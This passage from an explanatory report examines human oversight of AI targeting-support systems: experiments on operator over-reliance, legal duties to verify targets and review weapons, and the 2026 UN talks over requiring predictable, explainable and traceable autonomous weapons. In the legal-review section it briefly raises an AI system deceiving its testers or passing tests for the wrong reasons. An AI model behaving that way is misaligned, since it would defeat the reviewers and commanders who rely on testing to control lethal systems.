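Making operators question a recommendation has the best experimental support. *Engaging with AI* used questions to do this, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing functions", steps people must complete before they can decide, reduced over-reliance. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify information independently. A targeting screen could require the operator to enter one piece of evidence against the nomination before approving it. None of these studies tested this with targeting staff, who might learn to type anything that lets them proceed.

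There is only weak evidence that requiring operators to make their own judgement first is a strong safeguard. Participants in the drone simulation did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so the rule may have helped somewhat. Prolonged use of a tool may also influence operators' own judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. Operators would also need a second source of information, because the rule has little value if they judge from the same merged profile as the software.

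According to research summarised in *AI, Take the Wheel*, carefully implemented displays of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance. But these displays depend on accurate numbers. The West Point cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing, although the experimenters had made the advice equally accurate in both cases. An undeserved label would sway real operators just as much. The experiments did not test source dates, but CNN reported that warnings were ignored in the Minab case, which suggests that showing a date may not be enough.

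The main evidence for training is that the cadets performed better, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did. Differences in AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The nine-country results suggest that a short introductory course could make complete beginners more trusting of AI. Practice on cases with known errors, followed by feedback, would address the problem more directly than lessons on how AI works.

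Limits on tempo have the least experimental evidence, but the practical argument for them is strong. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Horowitz and Kahn found slightly more switching in harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with poorer images, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Reviewing each of those 50 for an hour would take five analysts working ten-hour days. A force without that many analysts would have to choose between attacking more slowly and checking less, as the army did with Lavender's list.

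## How much must humans understand under the law, and what have states agreed?

The law of armed conflict limits how much checking a force may give up for speed. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Article 36 applies earlier and requires a state developing or buying a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a legal review. Neither article mentions explanations, and lawyers disagree about how much of a system's reasoning anyone must understand.

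Israel and the United States never joined the protocol. Customary law still requires them to take feasible precautions, but lawyers disagree about whether it also requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States conducts these reviews under its own policy.

### Verifying a target without reasons

Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An officer whose troops are under fire may therefore check less than one who has a drone overhead and an hour to spare.

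An officer can sometimes verify a target without knowing why the software proposed it. If the software proposes a rocket launcher and a new image shows one, how the software chose it hardly matters. But if it proposes a man because of patterns in his phone data, the officer may have nothing to check except the data that produced his score. The officer then needs to know which items raised the score and how old they are. The duty to verify is therefore a stronger argument for explanations when the target is a person than when it is an object.

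Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, makes a broader case in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). A commander must honestly determine from the available facts whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Sullivan doubts that anyone can do this without understanding the basis for the system's output. He also thinks it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led to the nomination and how the system weighed it. A well-kept file could supply the information without any advance in explainable AI, but how the system weighed it depends on the model.

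Proportionality is harder, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Sullivan cites Germany's view that abstract calculations of military advantage are impossible. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, treats proportionality as a qualitative judgement for a reasonable commander and argues that fast, numerical recommendations can displace that judgement. If software merges harm and advantage into a single rating, the officer can't tell how many deaths are expected, or for how much advantage. Separate figures would help if the officer also knew how the software had estimated them. The formula that Israeli officers described for counting the people in a house was easy to explain, and anyone who knew it could see how it might go wrong.

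William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, tentatively argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that relying on an unexplained output need not taint a human decision. He reasons that commanders are entitled to assume that the equipment their state issues is lawful, so they may use it within the limits the state has set. This moves most of the burden from the commander to the legal reviewer.

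Sullivan writes mainly about judging a target and Boothby about deciding to use a system, so they disagree less than they seem to. A commander could lawfully switch on a targeting tool and still breach Article 57 by approving a target it nominated without doing a check that was feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold and develop IHL, holds that people must comply with the law and cannot hand that duty to a machine. On that view, a state's approval of the tool does not excuse the commander from verifying the target.

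### What a legal reviewer can test

A reviewer can test an opaque tool by running it on cases with known answers, counting its errors at different thresholds and feeding it old or incomplete data. Boothby adds that the tests must reproduce the kinds, sources and quantities of data that the system will receive in use. Testers should also check whether the system reliably alerts the operator when it malfunctions.

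But Boothby worries that a system could get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He wants testers to have a complete list of what could make a system fail, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself. It is hard to see how anyone could complete that list for a system whose workings they do not understand.

Boothby proposes that states set a minimum level of trustworthiness for each use, rather than demand full trust. On a scale of 0 to 10, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a 10, and other uses of force a high or very high score. This would work only if testers could measure trustworthiness, and he leaves open whether they can.

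Reviews also go out of date. In September 2026, states discussed a draft text on autonomous weapons that called for a new review after any modification with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon selects targets. New Zealand objected that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. It is unclear whether lowering a score threshold would count as a modification.

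Lawyers also dispute whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. On a narrow reading, a program that only advises people is no more a weapon than a map is. On a wider reading, it is part of the means or method of attack because the list it produces determines whom the bombs hit. Boothby assumes that weapon reviews include decision-support systems. If a state adopts the narrow reading and does not review such software, its commanders cannot assume that a lawyer has checked it.

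Joining the protocol does not guarantee a review either. In the UN transcript of the afternoon session, Ukraine's delegate points out that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the protocol have effective ones.

### Who answers for a mistake

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor generally must prove a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. In cases of attacks on civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An officer who approved a strike on a man the system scored at 0.87 may honestly have believed that the man was a fighter. If the screen showed no reasons for the score, the prosecutor can't point to one that the officer should have doubted.

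Someone who knows the average error rate still can't tell which names are wrong, so a court would have to decide whether it was reckless to approve any one name without further checks. The case would be stronger against a senior commander who knew the error rate and still ordered staff to stop checking.

An explanation could strengthen or weaken the case against an officer who approved a strike. If the screen showed that a score depended on one phone whose owner nobody had confirmed for two years, the officer could hardly plead ignorance. But a persuasive false explanation would give the officer a better defence than a score alone would.

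With decision support, a person still approves the attack. Türkiye told the September talks that individual criminal responsibility is still unsettled when a weapon selects and engages a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh responded to calls for softer wording by saying that autonomy must never become a legal shield.

A state can be responsible for a breach of IHL even if no individual is found guilty. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and most breaches do not require proof that anyone meant to break the law. If staff failed to take a feasible step to verify a target, the state is responsible however opaque the software was. Someone still has to prove that failure, though, and the state usually holds the relevant records.

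### The dispute over four words

States have negotiated these issues mainly in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 it drafted "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether they would become binding.

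The talks are about autonomous weapons, so tools that only advise a human largely fall outside them. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 limits its definition to systems that can engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, could not engage a target. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates on 4 September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. A targeting program connected to a weapon that can fire on its own might therefore meet the definition, even if an officer approves every shot.

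The December draft does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable", though it includes some of the ideas, such as understandable interfaces and effects that users can adequately anticipate. The chair restored the four words in the 2026 draft. By August, the draft called on states to ensure that autonomous weapons operate in a predictable and reliable manner and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. By then, the chair had also removed the qualifier "adequately".

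Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the wording when the group debated it on 2 September. It argued that a human can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate how the system will behave (predictability) and the system behaves that way consistently (reliability). It also argued that nobody can investigate an attack effectively or hold individuals accountable afterwards without traceability and explainability. The ICRC supported Pakistan and called the four terms "bridging concepts" that help users comply with the law by anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects.

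Pakistan's argument supports traceability more strongly than explainability, because investigators with good logs could establish a great deal about a strike without knowing how a neural network computed its output. Pakistan also tied explainability to what happens after an attack, so its argument does not show that a person needs an explanation before approving one.

Russia objected that the terms were undefined and that nobody knew how states would apply them. It offered to help define them but would not accept them as they stood. India had the same reservation about "explainable" and "traceable", and said it did not know what they would require of weapon designers. The complaint has some merit, and Utrecht University's delegation, which defended the ideas behind the words, called the uncertainty "a valid concern".

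The United States objected on different grounds, saying that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system. It offered to work with some of the terms if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its proposed wording would have states ensure, by testing for reliability, that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The ICRC answered that the group should do more than restate existing law. It pointed out that the CCW's own protocol on mines repeats the general rules and then adds specific ones for mines.

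The British delegation was concerned that some listeners might take "traceable" to mean that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable person. Britain said the technical term generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. It thought this was so close to explainability that the text could refer to that instead. But a force can keep a complete record of its data and approvals even when nobody can explain the model, so merging the terms could lose traceability, which is easier to put into practice.

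France wanted "adequately" restored because total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in weapons that use machine learning. Türkiye asked for the same qualifier before "predictable and reliable" because nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system. Norway thought a good-faith reading would not demand certainty, but was willing to consider the change. The qualifier would have made the text easier to accept, but it would not have settled how much explanation is enough, or for whom.

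| Position on 2 September 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keep all four terms | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Belgium |
| Keep the terms, with "adequately" or a similar qualifier | France, Australia, Singapore, Japan |
| Keep "explainable" and preferably drop "traceable" | United Kingdom |
| Keep only "predictable" and "reliable", with a qualifier | India, Israel |
| Refer to testing for reliability instead | United States |
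| Define the terms before including them | Russia |
| Delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" | China |

According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, Utrecht University suggested that the text could avoid the dispute by asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. That would have given armed forces a concrete task, which the word "traceable" alone does not.

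### The final night and the November conference

The final report contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post account of how states removed them, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed-door talks. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. They removed the requirement for weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Neither government responded to the Post's request for comment.

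China, India and Israel had also opposed the words "explainable" and "traceable" two days earlier, and Canada had asked to delete or move the reference to ethics. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

At the same meeting, the chair said that the adopted text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is closer to the American proposal than to the August draft. As he summarised it, the requirement concerns effects in general and would not require giving an operator the reasons for selecting a particular target. Human Rights Watch reports that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgement.

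Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said at the September talks that such control requires users to have an adequate functional understanding of a system and to limit its operation and effects. The ICRC also used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement urging states to act, which it issued on 18 November during the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva.

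Support for a binding treaty had grown by then. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 halfway through the November conference. But the conference needed consensus. After Russian objections and an all-night session, it agreed on 21 November only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Supporters of the four terms can try to restore them, but any party can block them again.

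### Rules that could reach decision support

The UN General Assembly opened a separate process on military AI with a resolution in December 2024. This process isn't limited to autonomous weapons, so it can also cover decision-support systems. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe the recent UN discussions as an additional forum for international norms. The discussions have produced no binding rule on explainability. The Political Declaration on military AI that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023 isn't binding either, and Sullivan notes that it doesn't mention explainability. It commits states only to transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

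The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, goes further than the language American diplomats accepted in Geneva. The 2023 version calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. It does not require a reason for each proposed target. Because the directive governs weapon systems, it is unclear how far it applies to separate targeting software such as Maven.

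The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.
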